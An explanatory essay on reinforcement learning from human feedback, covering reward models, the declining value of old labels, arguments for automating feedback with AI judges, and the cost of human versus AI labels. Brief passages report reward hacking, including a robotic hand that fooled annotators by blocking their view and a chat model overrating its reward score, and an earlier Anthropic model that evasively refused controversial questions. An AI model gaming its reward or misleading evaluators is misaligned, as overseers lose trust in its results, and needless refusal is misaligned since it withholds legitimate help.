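# The cost and speed of human feedback in training frontier AI models, and the competitive pressure to automate it

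## How human preference labels are collected and used in training

The company developing a large language model first trains it to predict text, using a vast amount of writing, until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. That skill alone does not make the model a useful assistant. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with more questions about capitals, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a textbook by a researcher who has trained many openly released models. Post-training is developers' name for everything they do to the model after this first stage.

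Developers pay annotators (people who judge, write or correct material for training and testing) to read two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Each recorded choice is a preference label. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these labels to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which responses people would prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and is now one of several components of post-training.

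### One label from start to finish

In one prompt from Lambert's book, a user is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. Response A sympathises and suggests one practice run followed by rest. Response B tells the user to practise a few times and stop overthinking it. An annotator who reads both might pick A.

The details of this step vary between developers. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta reports that annotators for its chat model wrote the prompts themselves, then chose between responses from two variants of the model, which Meta used so that the responses would differ. Annotators also recorded how much better the chosen response was, on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure".

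The label joins many thousands of others, and the developer trains the reward model on the whole set. The reward model is usually a language model too, with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, the score. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two responses. The probability depends only on the difference between them, so adding ten points to both leaves it unchanged, and equal scores give a probability of one half.

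Suppose that partway through training, the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. The gap is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that an annotator prefers A. Training tries to reduce the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the annotator's actual choice. The annotator chose A, so the loss is −ln(0.73), or about 0.31. If the annotator had chosen B, the loss would have been about 1.31 and the correction much stronger. The label for A raises A's score a little and lowers B's a little. Once the gap reaches 3, the loss is about 0.05 and the label has almost no further effect on the scores.

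The annotator is no longer involved at this point. The developer gives the language model a new prompt, the model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. This process repeats for tens of thousands of prompts.

The score is only an estimate of what people would prefer, and a model under enough pressure to raise it will come upon responses that score well for bad reasons. Developers therefore hold the model back. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the standard recipe, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained the model to maximise the score minus a penalty:

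r(x, y) − β log(π_new(y | x) / π_start(y | x))

In this expression, x is the prompt, y is the response, and the two π terms are the probabilities that the new model and the starting model give to that response. The penalty grows as the new model gives higher probability to responses that the starting model would rarely have written, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of Meta's model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In version 12, the win rate rose to 70.7% according to the reward model for user traffic, while successful versions had stayed between roughly 50% and 65%. But in a live test with users, the company's measure of engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

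When a round of reinforcement learning ends, the updated model writes new responses, annotators compare those, and the loop starts again.

### Why developers ask for a choice and not an answer

Developers also pay annotators to write ideal answers for a model to imitate, but most people can recognise good work that they could not produce. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) designed the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to use this ability. Almost anyone can tell which of two short clips of a simulated one-legged robot looks more like a backflip, even though few people could steer the robot through one. The team also found that people were more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. Lambert likewise notes that telling a good written answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

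Meta's experience with Llama 2 suggests a second reason to collect comparisons rather than written examples. The company stopped collecting written examples after 27,540 of them. When the team checked 180 examples by hand, it found that the model's outputs were often competitive with what annotators had written, and it concluded that it could shift annotation effort towards comparisons. A model that already writes about as well as its annotators gains little from imitating them, but they may still be able to pick the better of two outputs.

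However, a comparison carries very little information, whereas a written answer gives the model something to imitate at every word. A choice between two responses has two possible outcomes, so it conveys at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. It usually conveys less. If one response was already known to have a 73% chance of being chosen, learning the annotator's choice yields about 0.84 bits on average. Some of that is noise, since the annotators who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

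Annotators can record more than which response they prefer, but training does not always use the extra detail. Some early work, including Anthropic's, used an eight-point preference scale, which according to Lambert the developers still reduced to a binary signal when they trained the reward model. Meta kept part of the detail by requiring a larger score gap for pairs that annotators had marked as clearly different. OpenAI had annotators rank several responses at once. A ranking of nine responses produces 36 pairs, but these overlap, because if A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C. Nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking contains about 18.5 bits of information rather than 36. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the overlapping pairs together as if they were separate data points, the reward model overfitted after a single pass.

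### Why labels lose value as the model changes

On-policy data means labels on responses produced by the model being trained or a recent version of it. ("Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for whatever is choosing the actions, here the language model.)

Suppose the first batch of labels mostly compares rambling answers with clear ones. The reward model learns to reward clarity, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to stop rambling. The language model then produces two clear answers that differ in whether a particular claim is correct. The old labels are still accurate, but they contain little information about this difference because they concern a mistake the model no longer makes. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the method, gives the same explanation in terms of scores: the initial model's outputs mostly earn low rewards, so a reward model trained on them can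 become miscalibrated at the high end, where the improved model's outputs fall.

Reward models are also least accurate on close calls. Meta's helpfulness model for Llama 2 predicted 80.7% of annotators' choices when they had marked one response "significantly better", and 54.7% when the difference was negligible.

In one test, Christiano and colleagues trained agents using only simulated labels gathered at the start of training. On the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) compared chat models trained with repeated rounds of fresh labels against models trained on a fixed dataset, and annotators clearly preferred the models trained with fresh labels. For Llama 2, Meta collected labels weekly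 and gathered new ones on the latest model before each round of tuning.

The most detailed recent figures come from Nie and colleagues, who trained a reward model at each of four dates in 2024, using all the labels available by then, and tested each model on every batch. The table gives the percentage of annotators' choices that each model predicted correctly. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Reward model trained on labels up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
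|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

A reward model's accuracy on labels for stored conversations fell from 72% to 57% within about a month. In conversations that annotators held live with the model, accuracy on later batches was between 50% and 55%. Changes in the model may not explain the whole drop, because the users' conversations and the questions put to annotators were changing over the same months. Reward models trained on newer labels did about as well on the old batches as the original had (lower left of the table), so the new labels did not contradict the old ones.

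Labels on responses from other companies' models also seem to transfer badly. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) trained a reward model on responses from GPT-4, Llama, Mistral and others, then tested it on pairs of responses from the model it was meant to improve. The reward model matched the human choice 56% of the time.

Developers differ in how they handle older labels. Meta included public datasets in the training data for Llama 2's reward models and saw no harm from them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that, for the image-handling part of Llama 3, Meta kept only recent batches and dropped those that were too far off-policy, for instance because the underlying model had changed. Either way, a developer that keeps improving its model has to keep buying labels, and any delay in delivery shortens the time they are useful.

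### From video games to chatbots

Researchers had trained systems on human judgements before 2017, but that year Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind became the first to make the method practical for large neural networks. Contractors compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds per pair. With 700 labels per task, simulated robots performed nearly as well as when they were trained on the task's true score. Atari games took 5,500 labels each, with more mixed results. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from 900 labels, which one person provided in less than an hour.

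Those numbers are small for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They were enough because the reward model scored all of the agent's interactions, so people had to give feedback on less than 1% of them. The researchers estimated that this reduced the human feedback needed by a factor of roughly a thousand, which brought the cost of the labels down to about the cost of the computing.

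OpenAI then moved the method to text, starting with narrow tasks such as summarising, and in 2022 to general instructions with InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The work had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote model answers, and the team trained GPT-3, OpenAI's existing language model, to imitate them. This used about 13,000 training prompts.
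2. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,207 prompts, about 80% of which came from OpenAI's customers. That works out at somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. The team trained the reward model on these.
3. The team ran reinforcement learning against the reward model on 31,144 customer prompts, with no human labels at all.

Annotators preferred the responses of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The second and third steps can in principle repeat indefinitely, but most of the comparisons for InstructGPT came from models that had been through only the first step. ChatGPT followed within the year. OpenAI trained it with the same methods but collected the data slightly differently. By mid-2023 Meta had gathered 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2.

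### Who supplies the judgement

Developers usually hire annotators through a data vendor, a company that recruits and manages annotators and sells their work. The developer writes the instructions and decides which prompts and responses to send out. When Meta was buying written answers for Llama 2, it found that data from different vendors led to markedly different model performance.

Human feedback therefore comes from a fairly specific group of people following someone else's instructions. InstructGPT's annotators were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia who had passed a screening test, and OpenAI's researchers settled edge cases for them in a shared chat room. To save money, OpenAI had only one annotator label most comparisons. The annotators' preferences were partly shared, however. Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models trained on some annotators'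 labels predicted the other annotators' preferences with 69.6% accuracy, only slightly below the 72.4% they achieved for the annotators they were trained on.

A reward model, rather than people, scored every response that InstructGPT produced during reinforcement learning. Meta says a reward model "can then automate preference decisions", and reward models have stood in for annotators in this way since 2017. A developer that replaces its annotators with an AI judge, a language model that compares responses, can leave the reward model and the reinforcement learning as they were. The dispute about automating feedback is mostly about who or what supplies the labels used to train the reward model. For tasks with a checkable answer, such as mathematics and code, however, developers can do without preference labels altogether.

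## Three views of why developers automate feedback

Some developers that have replaced annotators with AI judges have published their reasons, and people outside those teams explain the change differently. On the efficiency view, developers automate for ordinary business reasons, because human labels are scarce, slow and expensive. Proponents of this view also expect that developers will later have to automate, because people will be unable to judge what the best models produce. On the scarcity view, developers lack good human judgement more than anything else, and automating the easy judgements makes the hard ones more valuable. On the rivalry view, developers automate sooner than the evidence on quality justifies, because each fears falling behind the others.

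### Automation as efficiency, and later as necessity

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) made the best-known early case for automating feedback. The researchers had a language model choose the less harmful of two responses using a short list of written principles, while people still labeled responses for helpfulness. They gave four reasons for doing this and hardly mentioned price in any of them.

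One reason was the time it takes to change the behaviour a model is trained for. Annotators for Anthropic's earlier chat model had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. The resulting model often refused controversial questions, and after an objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic now wanted a model that would decline and explain why, so the old labels reflected a preference the company no longer wanted. Annotators could apply the new standard, and Anthropic told them to favour the less evasive of two equally harmless responses when they compared the finished models. But new human labels require writing new instructions and buying another batch, while a developer using an AI judge can edit a principle and run the labelling again.

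Transparency was another reason to automate feedback, and it would apply even if human labels were free. RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of labels, and even when a developer publishes them, "no one can feasibly understand or summarize the collective impact". Anyone can read a short list of principles and object to a specific one. Bai and colleagues concede that they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and they think a wider group should rewrite them.

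The other two reasons were to get rid of the evasiveness and to "scale supervision", meaning to use AI so that a smaller amount of better human oversight achieves more. Bai and colleagues say their long-term aim is to make human supervision "as efficacious as possible", not to remove it. They also warn that handing judgements to a model automates decisions further and may hide how those decisions are made.

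Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google make the economic case most plainly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They tested reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which is RLHF with an AI judge supplying the labels. They describe the dependence on high-quality human labels as an obstacle to using RLHF at scale. On their tasks, people liked models trained on AI labels about as much as models trained on human labels. Where that holds, a developer who uses AI labels saves money and time and gives up little.

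Lee and colleagues also address the problem of reward models going out of date as the language model changes. They drop the reward model and have an AI judge score each response during training. This leaves no labels to go out of date, but the model in training can still produce responses that the judge overrates.

The arguments so far are about convenience, but there is an older argument that automating feedback is necessary. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out a research plan, mostly from DeepMind, for training systems on learned estimates of what people want. The plan depends on the same assumption as RLHF, that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate a result than to produce it.

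The assumption is of no help when an unaided person cannot evaluate the result either. Leike and colleagues give examples such as machine code, a folded protein, the internal workings of a neural network, and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, where the effects may take years to appear. They propose to handle such cases in steps:

1. People train a first model on a task they can judge unaided.
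2. That model helps them judge the work of a second model on a harder task, for instance by summarising it or checking parts of it.
3. The second model helps them judge a third, and so on.

Suppose the task is to write a fantasy novel. Having a person read the whole novel for each judgement is slow and expensive. But the person could use AI assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how each character develops. These jobs are easier than writing the novel, and people can check the results and train models to do the work.

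Leike and colleagues compare the scheme to statements in logic. Ordinary human feedback resembles checking a claim of the form

∃x φ(x)

which reads "there is an x for which φ is true". The model supplies x, a piece of work, and the person checks φ, whether the work is good. Checking can be much easier than finding. Nobody knows a fast general method for finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once, but it takes little time to check a trip that someone proposes. Adding one assistant gives

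∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

which reads "there is an x such that φ is true for every y". Here x might be a research paper and y an objection from a reviewing model. The paper is good if it survives every objection, and the person only has to judge whether it survives the one in front of them. Each further assistant adds another layer. If the analogy holds, someone with modest abilities could supervise very difficult work, provided that the assistants find the objections that matter.

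As the chain grows, people do a smaller share of the judging, and their feedback becomes what Leike and colleagues call "increasingly leveraged". The plan is designed to automate more of the judging as models become more capable. Its designers list its weak points. If nobody thinks to check some aspect of the work, the model may do anything with that aspect. Small mistakes by an early assistant might also grow into larger ones further up the chain, and in 2018 the designers left open whether this would happen.

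Some of the best support for the necessity argument comes from critics of current practice. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the faults of RLHF into those that better methods could fix and those that would remain. It puts people's inability to judge difficult work in the second group. Paying annotators more would not have solved the problem in either of two experiments it cites. In one, people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. In the other, a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the viewer. The annotators saw only flat images, so they could not tell that the hand was not reaching for the object.

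However, this argument implies only that people need help judging. Leike and colleagues keep a person at every step of the chain, so their argument doesn't justify leaving people out. A developer that has an AI judge label everything overnight needs a separate reason to trust the judge.

### Human judgement as the scarce input

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, start from the same shortage but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They say that reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in reasoning, and that it needs good problems whose answers a program can verify. Creating these problems often takes an expert, and expert labour is getting more expensive while computing chips are getting cheaper. They estimate that human data already costs developers more than the computing for their final training runs,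 and they expect it to become the bottleneck for AI progress if the trends continue.

When a product needs two inputs together and one becomes much cheaper, producers make more of the product and want more of the other input. A developer with a nearly free supply of AI judgements can train on far more tasks. For each kind of task, someone still has to decide what counts as a good answer and check whether the AI judge correctly identifies one. Demand for people may therefore rise, unless AI judges can take over that work too.

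In his textbook, Lambert writes that AI feedback "will never fully replace human data, even for evaluation". His rule of thumb is that human data has high noise (errors in all directions) and low bias (errors in the same direction), while AI data has low noise and high bias.

The difference matters because noise averages out. Suppose each annotator picks the better of two responses 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of three annotators is right about 78% of the time, and a majority of eleven about 92%. A developer doesn't have to hire eleven people for every pair, because a reward model trained on many thousands of single labels averages out their errors in a similar way. But suppose an AI judge always favours the longer response. Asking it eleven times won't correct the mistake, and a reward model trained on its labels will learn to score longer responses higher.

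Anthropic's evasive chat model is an exception to this rule. If rewarding evasiveness was an error, the annotators' errors were all in the same direction, and collecting more labels under the same instructions would have made the model more reliably evasive. Casper and colleagues note that annotators can share misconceptions, and that developers often pay them per example, which rewards haste. They also cite evidence that people doing this sort of work increasingly use chatbots to do it, in which case the developer pays human rates for labels that carry the AI's bias.

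Lambert thinks AI-written material has largely replaced human writing as a source of example answers, because the best models now write better ones than most people can at scale. He finds the picture for preference labels mixed. In academic studies, AI labels work about as well as human ones, but frontier developers still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. In evaluation, AI judges score answers cheaply, but people still have to create the tests and establish the right answers. He thinks people remain essential at the edge of what models can do.

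Lambert's best evidence is perhaps that frontier developers still pay for human labels. These companies could replace the labels for very little money, and they know more about the results than any outsider. But they might be paying out of caution, or because rivals do. One explanation people offer is that human data gives developers finer control over their products, but Lambert himself says nobody has studied whether it does.

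Mercor, a data vendor that serves this demand, recruits professionals to train and test AI models. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Brendan Foody (2026), writes that as models grow more capable, "the demand for specialized, domain-specific knowledge compounds". He argues that professional work depends on two kinds of knowledge that no model has by default: how people do a task, and how a particular company wants it done. The United States has more than 800 occupations, and each includes work that nobody has yet tested a model on.

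In Fortune (2025), Foody predicted that "we'll automate maybe two-thirds of knowledge work", and the magazine reports that he expects the new market for human evaluators to employ millions. The two predictions are compatible if people must first define good work in every job that AI takes over. "Knowing what good looks like" is the scarcest resource, according to the subtitle of his Conversations with Tyler interview, *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*. The interview's summary says that developers want rubrics, written lists of criteria for scoring a response, from his experts more than they want raw text. Mercor pays the poets among these experts $150 an hour.

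Foody has a financial interest in saying that expert judgement is scarce, because his company, Mercor, sells it. His 2026 post announces that Mercor has raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, which depends on demand for expert judgement continuing to grow. He also sees orders from frontier developers that outsiders don't, so his opinion is some evidence of demand. But the post gives no figures to support its claim about compounding demand.

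As models improve, new tasks appear at the edge of what they can do, but old tasks disappear when a model overtakes the experts who used to correct it. Demand for experts grows only if new tasks appear faster than old ones disappear. Foody, Zhu and Kang assume that they will. If Leike and colleagues are right that models will eventually do work that no unaided person can judge, then at some point they won't, at least for experts working alone.

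### Rivalry as the reason for the timing

The rivalry view starts from the argument in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) that companies racing to release products will tend to release the first ones they can rather than the safest. Rigorous safety procedures slow a company down, so it risks losing the market to a competitor that doesn't follow them. Even managers who would prefer to take care are therefore likely to rush too. No company gains by slowing down alone, even though everyone might be better off if all of them slowed down.

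The same reasoning applies to replacing people with AI. As AI becomes quicker and cheaper than human workers at more tasks, a company that keeps its workers will struggle to compete, like a clothing firm that still uses hand looms. Hendrycks and colleagues extend this to AI research. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at a hundred times human speed. A developer even partway to that point would find it very hard to wait weeks for a batch of human labels if its rivals did not have to.

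Their evidence comes mostly from other industries. In the 1960s, Ford was losing sales to imported cars and planned to design and build a new model, the Pinto, in only 25 months. The car had a fuel tank that could explode when another car hit it from behind. Their evidence from AI is a 2023 internal email in which a Microsoft executive called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later.

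Hendrycks and colleagues make this case about automation and safety in general, but it plausibly extends to preference labels. Customers can see when a model comes out and how it scores on public tests, but they cannot see who judged its training data, so that judging is a likely place for a developer to save time.

In July 2023, Casper and colleagues questioned the quality of AI feedback, though they accepted that it can be far cheaper and more practical than human feedback. They warned that AI judges can share failures that people don't have, such as a weakness to inputs designed to fool them. In three sets of experiments, people and AI disagreed in up to 10%, 22% and 46% of cases. A developer that uses an AI judge to make a model behave well must also first make sure that the judge behaves well, and using another AI judge to check this raises the same problem. They concluded that it was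 uncertain whether AI feedback could safely supplement human feedback.

The disagreement figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Casper and colleagues also report that annotators in three well-known studies agreed with each other, or with the researchers, only 63% to 77% of the time, so an AI judge that disagrees with a person in 22% of cases may be doing as well as a second person would. The bootstrapping problem is more serious, because a judge could agree with people on every case they can check and still be wrong about cases they can't check.

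Casper and colleagues warn that competition between developers can produce harmful races by setting competitiveness against caution, but they do not say that competition drives developers to AI feedback. They attribute cutting corners on data to limited budgets, which a company without rivals would also have. Their example is a developer that takes free feedback from its users, some of whom may be trying to corrupt the model.

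The rivalry view of feedback therefore requires believing both that developers switched before they had good evidence that AI judges were good enough, and that they would have waited longer without rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe disasters at organisations under little competitive pressure, including Chernobyl and the space shuttle Challenger, so a developer's haste or carelessness does not by itself show that competition caused it.

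Commercial rivalry did not give researchers the idea of automating feedback, which is a problem for a strong version of this view. Leike and colleagues published their plan four years before ChatGPT, and *Constitutional AI* appeared within weeks of ChatGPT's release, too soon for the race that followed to have prompted the work. Rivalry could still have affected how quickly companies adopted the idea and how much checking they did first.

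### Where the views are compatible

A developer can automate nearly all of its feedback and still spend more on people than before. Suppose, in an invented example, that it buys a million human labels at $5 each, for $5 million. It then gives 950,000 of them to an AI judge and pays specialists $200 per label for the hardest 50,000. It has automated 95% of its labels, but its bill for human work has doubled to $10 million. It would be correct to say either that labelling had become much more efficient or that human judgement had become scarcer, depending on whether one counted labels or dollars.

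The efficiency and scarcity views are close, even as their proponents state them. Bai and colleagues ask for a smaller quantity of higher-quality human supervision, which is very like the service that Foody sells. Lambert holds both views. He advises beginners to try AI feedback first, and expects them to add human feedback as their operations grow. At the start of 2025, he wrote in *The state of post-training in 2025*, a post on his newsletter Interconnects, that AI can replace people at most stages of post-training with a "good enough" outcome, and that all the frontier developers still relied on human data for parts of the work.

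A researcher without much money may settle for a slightly worse model because the alternative is no model. A frontier developer can afford a better one, but what it considers "good enough" depends partly on what its competitors are about to release. It may therefore automate feedback both because AI labels are cheap and because it is under pressure to hurry.

Competition was part of the founding argument for scalable feedback. Leike and colleagues wanted the training of well-behaved systems to cost no more than other kinds of training, so that nobody would have an incentive to skip it. If they were right, cheap feedback makes a race less dangerous, because careful training no longer puts a developer at a disadvantage. Hendrycks and colleagues also think competition shapes what developers do, but they would answer that the same savings tempt developers to remove the people who would notice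 when something goes wrong.

Competition can also lead developers to collect more human data. If frontier developers guard their preference labels as an advantage, as Lambert reports, a developer that fears its rivals has a reason to outbid them for the best annotators. Competition could therefore increase or reduce automation.

### Where the views part

The views differ first on cost. The efficiency view holds only if AI labels are much cheaper than human labels of similar quality, even after including the cost of checking the AI judge. If AI labels are cheaper only for easy judgements, and the price of difficult judgements is rising, that is evidence for the scarcity view.

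Delay is separate from cost, because a cheap label can still arrive too late to be useful. Better management would remove some of the reason to automate if human feedback takes weeks mainly because developers write unclear instructions and change their minds. If the delay comes from the time people need to read and think, developers can shorten it only by relying less on people. The rivalry view depends heavily on delay, since a few weeks matter far more to a company that expects a competitor's release next month.

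The quality view depends on whether AI judges were good enough when developers began to rely on them, and the answer may differ by task. According to Interconnects, AI feedback became usable with models about as capable as GPT-4, which arrived in 2023, but Anthropic had trained a model on AI labels for harmlessness in 2022. Either Anthropic moved early or harmlessness was easier to judge. A developer that switched after careful tests gives little support to the rivalry view, however many competitors it had.

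Total spending on human work is the clearest way to test the efficiency view against the scarcity view. If automation mainly replaces people, this spending should fall, or at least grow much more slowly than overall training spending. If Zhu, Kang and Foody are right, it should rise as automation spreads and shift from general annotators to specialists.

Whether competition causes developers to automate feedback is the hardest question to settle, because every frontier developer has had rivals since ChatGPT was released, and we can't observe what they would have done without them. The available evidence is indirect: whether developers under more pressure automated earlier than others with similar models and budgets, whether they shortened their checks when a rival was about to release something, and what their staff said at the time about the reasons.

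## What a human label costs and what an AI label costs

Developers pay annotators for their time, but what they need is usable labels, and several costs come between the two. The price of one usable label is roughly

c_h = (w × t × k / a) × (1 + v) + g

Here w is the annotator's hourly pay, t is the number of hours one comparison takes, k is the number of annotators who judge each pair, a is the share of work that passes quality control, v is the data vendor's markup, and g is what the developer spends per pair on managing the work.

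An annotator who earns $20 an hour and needs three minutes per comparison costs $1 in pay per judgement (all the numbers in this example are invented). If a fifth of the work fails quality control, the pay per usable label rises to $1.25. A vendor's markup of 60% makes that $2, and 50 cents for management brings the price to $2.50. Having three people judge every pair would raise it to $6.50. Replacing the single annotator with a specialist who earns $150 an hour and needs fifteen minutes would raise it to $75.50, about thirty times the original price.

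### Pay, time and rejected work

Crowd work is still cheap. *SHARD* (2026), a paper on safety training, paid workers $12 an hour on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Workers had to come from one of four English-speaking countries and have at least 5,000 approved tasks, and three people judged each pair. The 70 full-time annotators in Beijing who labelled the safety dataset *BeaverTails* (2023) earned an estimated $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, roughly twice the local minimum wage or more.

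The time per comparison varies much more than crowd pay does. The contractors who compared short video clips for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per pair, which at $12 an hour would cost between one and two cents. Adults read roughly 240 words a minute, so two 500-word answers take more than four minutes to read, before any time spent judging them. Conversations take longer. Lambert notes that developers normally collect a label only on the last reply, so an annotator may work through a whole conversation to produce one label. A developer can instead ask for a choice at every turn and continue with the chosen reply, which yields more labels for the same amount of reading.

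The cost of rejected work is harder to see in a price list. For *BeaverTails*, inspectors sampled each batch and accepted it only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels. Agreement started at 60–70% and took two months to reach 88–92%. Much of the early disagreement came from the instructions, because researchers and annotators had different ideas of what counts as a harmless answer to a harmful question. At 40 hours a week and $8 an hour, a team of 70 costs about $22,000 a week, so those two months would have cost a little under $200,000 in wages. Some of the work was presumably usable, but human labelling has start-up costs too.

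Commercial buyers have the same problem. In Lambert's example of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones. Discarding a third of the labels raises the cost of each one kept by 50%. Lambert thinks developers have probably wasted millions of dollars on labels they never used in a final model.

The vendor's markup is the hardest part of the price to estimate from outside. According to Lambert, vendors are short of annotators, favour large buyers and famous names, and often discount the first batches to win a customer. Two developers may therefore pay different prices for the same work.

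### A worked comparison at 2023 prices

Lee and colleagues estimated both prices in an appendix to their comparison of RLHF and RLAIF. Their example is a summarising task in which the annotator reads a Reddit post and two candidate summaries, 304 words in all on average. Google Cloud's annotation service charged between $90 and $129 per 1,000 units of 50 words. The midpoint is about 11 cents per unit, so a human label costs

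304 × $0.11 / 50 ≈ $0.67

For the AI label they used the price of GPT-4, which was 3 cents per 1,000 input tokens and 6 cents per 1,000 output tokens. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) The prompt averaged 830 tokens, and the AI judge wrote 61 tokens of reasoning:

830 × $0.03 / 1,000 + 61 × $0.06 / 1,000 ≈ $0.029

AI judges sometimes favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Lee and colleagues therefore had the judge assess each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results. In a footnote, they put the cost of both assessments together at $0.057, which they round to $0.06. That makes the AI label a little under twelve times cheaper than a human one, or "over 10x" in their words.

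The paper states that its cost comparison leaves out the cost of training annotators, the difference in cost between expert and crowd annotators, and the cost of setting up the AI judge. The first two omissions make human labels look cheaper than they are, and the third does the same for AI labels.

The estimate also has gaps that the researchers don't list. The human labels came from datasets that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published, and the AI judge was Google's own PaLM 2, so the estimate doesn't record what anyone paid. It also seems to omit a step. In the procedure they describe, the judge writes its reasoning, then processes the whole prompt again with the reasoning attached before choosing. A customer paying GPT-4 prices for both passes would have spent about $0.11 per pair, making the AI label six times cheaper rather than twelve. (A judge that writes its reasoning and its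 choice in one pass avoids the extra cost.) Human labels could also have cost more than estimated. A developer who wanted three people to judge each pair, as the researchers did when they evaluated their finished models, would have paid about $2 per pair.

At the same per-word rate, a human label costs about $2.40 for a 100-word prompt with two 500-word answers and about $6.60 for a 3,000-word conversation. An AI label also costs more for longer text, so the ratio between the two prices stays about the same while the saving in dollars grows.

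### Prices that researchers and developers have reported

For *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) paid $100 for about 50,000 comparisons by GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheap OpenAI model, or about 0.2 cents each. They paid Mechanical Turk workers $720 for 2,000 comparisons, or 36 cents each, about 180 times as much.

The workers earned more than $18 an hour, so 36 cents paid for at most 72 seconds of work. The researchers asked two people about each pair, which gave each person an average of at most 36 seconds to read a Reddit post and its summaries, so they were probably skimming. For the AI labels, the researchers chose GPT-3.5 Turbo because its output tokens cost a fiftieth as much as GPT-4's. If the input tokens had the same price ratio, GPT-4 would have cost about 10 cents per comparison, and the human labels would have cost less than four times as much.

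Some AI labels are also unusable. Bansal and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and recorded a tie when the model's choice changed with the order. Only about 32,800 of roughly 49,200 comparisons gave a decisive preference, so a third of the labels were useless for training, and each usable label cost 0.3 cents.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reports a cost of $1,000 for 6,000 human annotations, at $18 an hour with four workers per item, and $600 for 46,500 AI comparisons. *HRLAIF* (2024) puts human annotation in China at ¥6.3 (about 90 US cents) per pair, with three annotators. Labelling all nine responses to a prompt cost about ¥150 with people and ¥0.32 with GPT-3.5 Turbo. An AI procedure with several stages for mathematics and multiple-choice questions cost ¥0.03 more per prompt and raised overall label accuracy by almost ten percentage points.

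Lambert's figures are closer to what commercial developers pay. At the start of 2025, Interconnects priced human preference labels at about $5–20 each and AI labels at under a cent. His textbook's 2026 estimate is $1 or more per human label, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and still under a cent per AI label.

| Source | Human label | AI label | Human price as a multiple of AI price |
|---|---|---|---|
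| Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023 | $0.17 per annotation | $0.013 | 13 |
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 prices | $0.67 | $0.06 | 12 |
| *HRLAIF*, 2024 | ¥150 per prompt | ¥0.32–0.35 per prompt | about 430–470 |
| Bansal and colleagues, 2024 | $0.36 | $0.002 | 180 |
| Interconnects, start of 2025 | $5–20 | under $0.01 | over 500 |
| Lambert, 2026 | $1 to over $10 | under $0.01 | over 100 |

The last two rows don't show that the price of human labels fell. The ranges overlap, Lambert doesn't say how he arrived at either, and his 2026 estimate uses GPT-4o, released in 2024, as its "frontier" judge. The top of the 2025 range also looks too high for a large order. At $20 each, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 would have cost $28 million, more than the $10–20 million that Interconnects estimates for all of that model's post-training.

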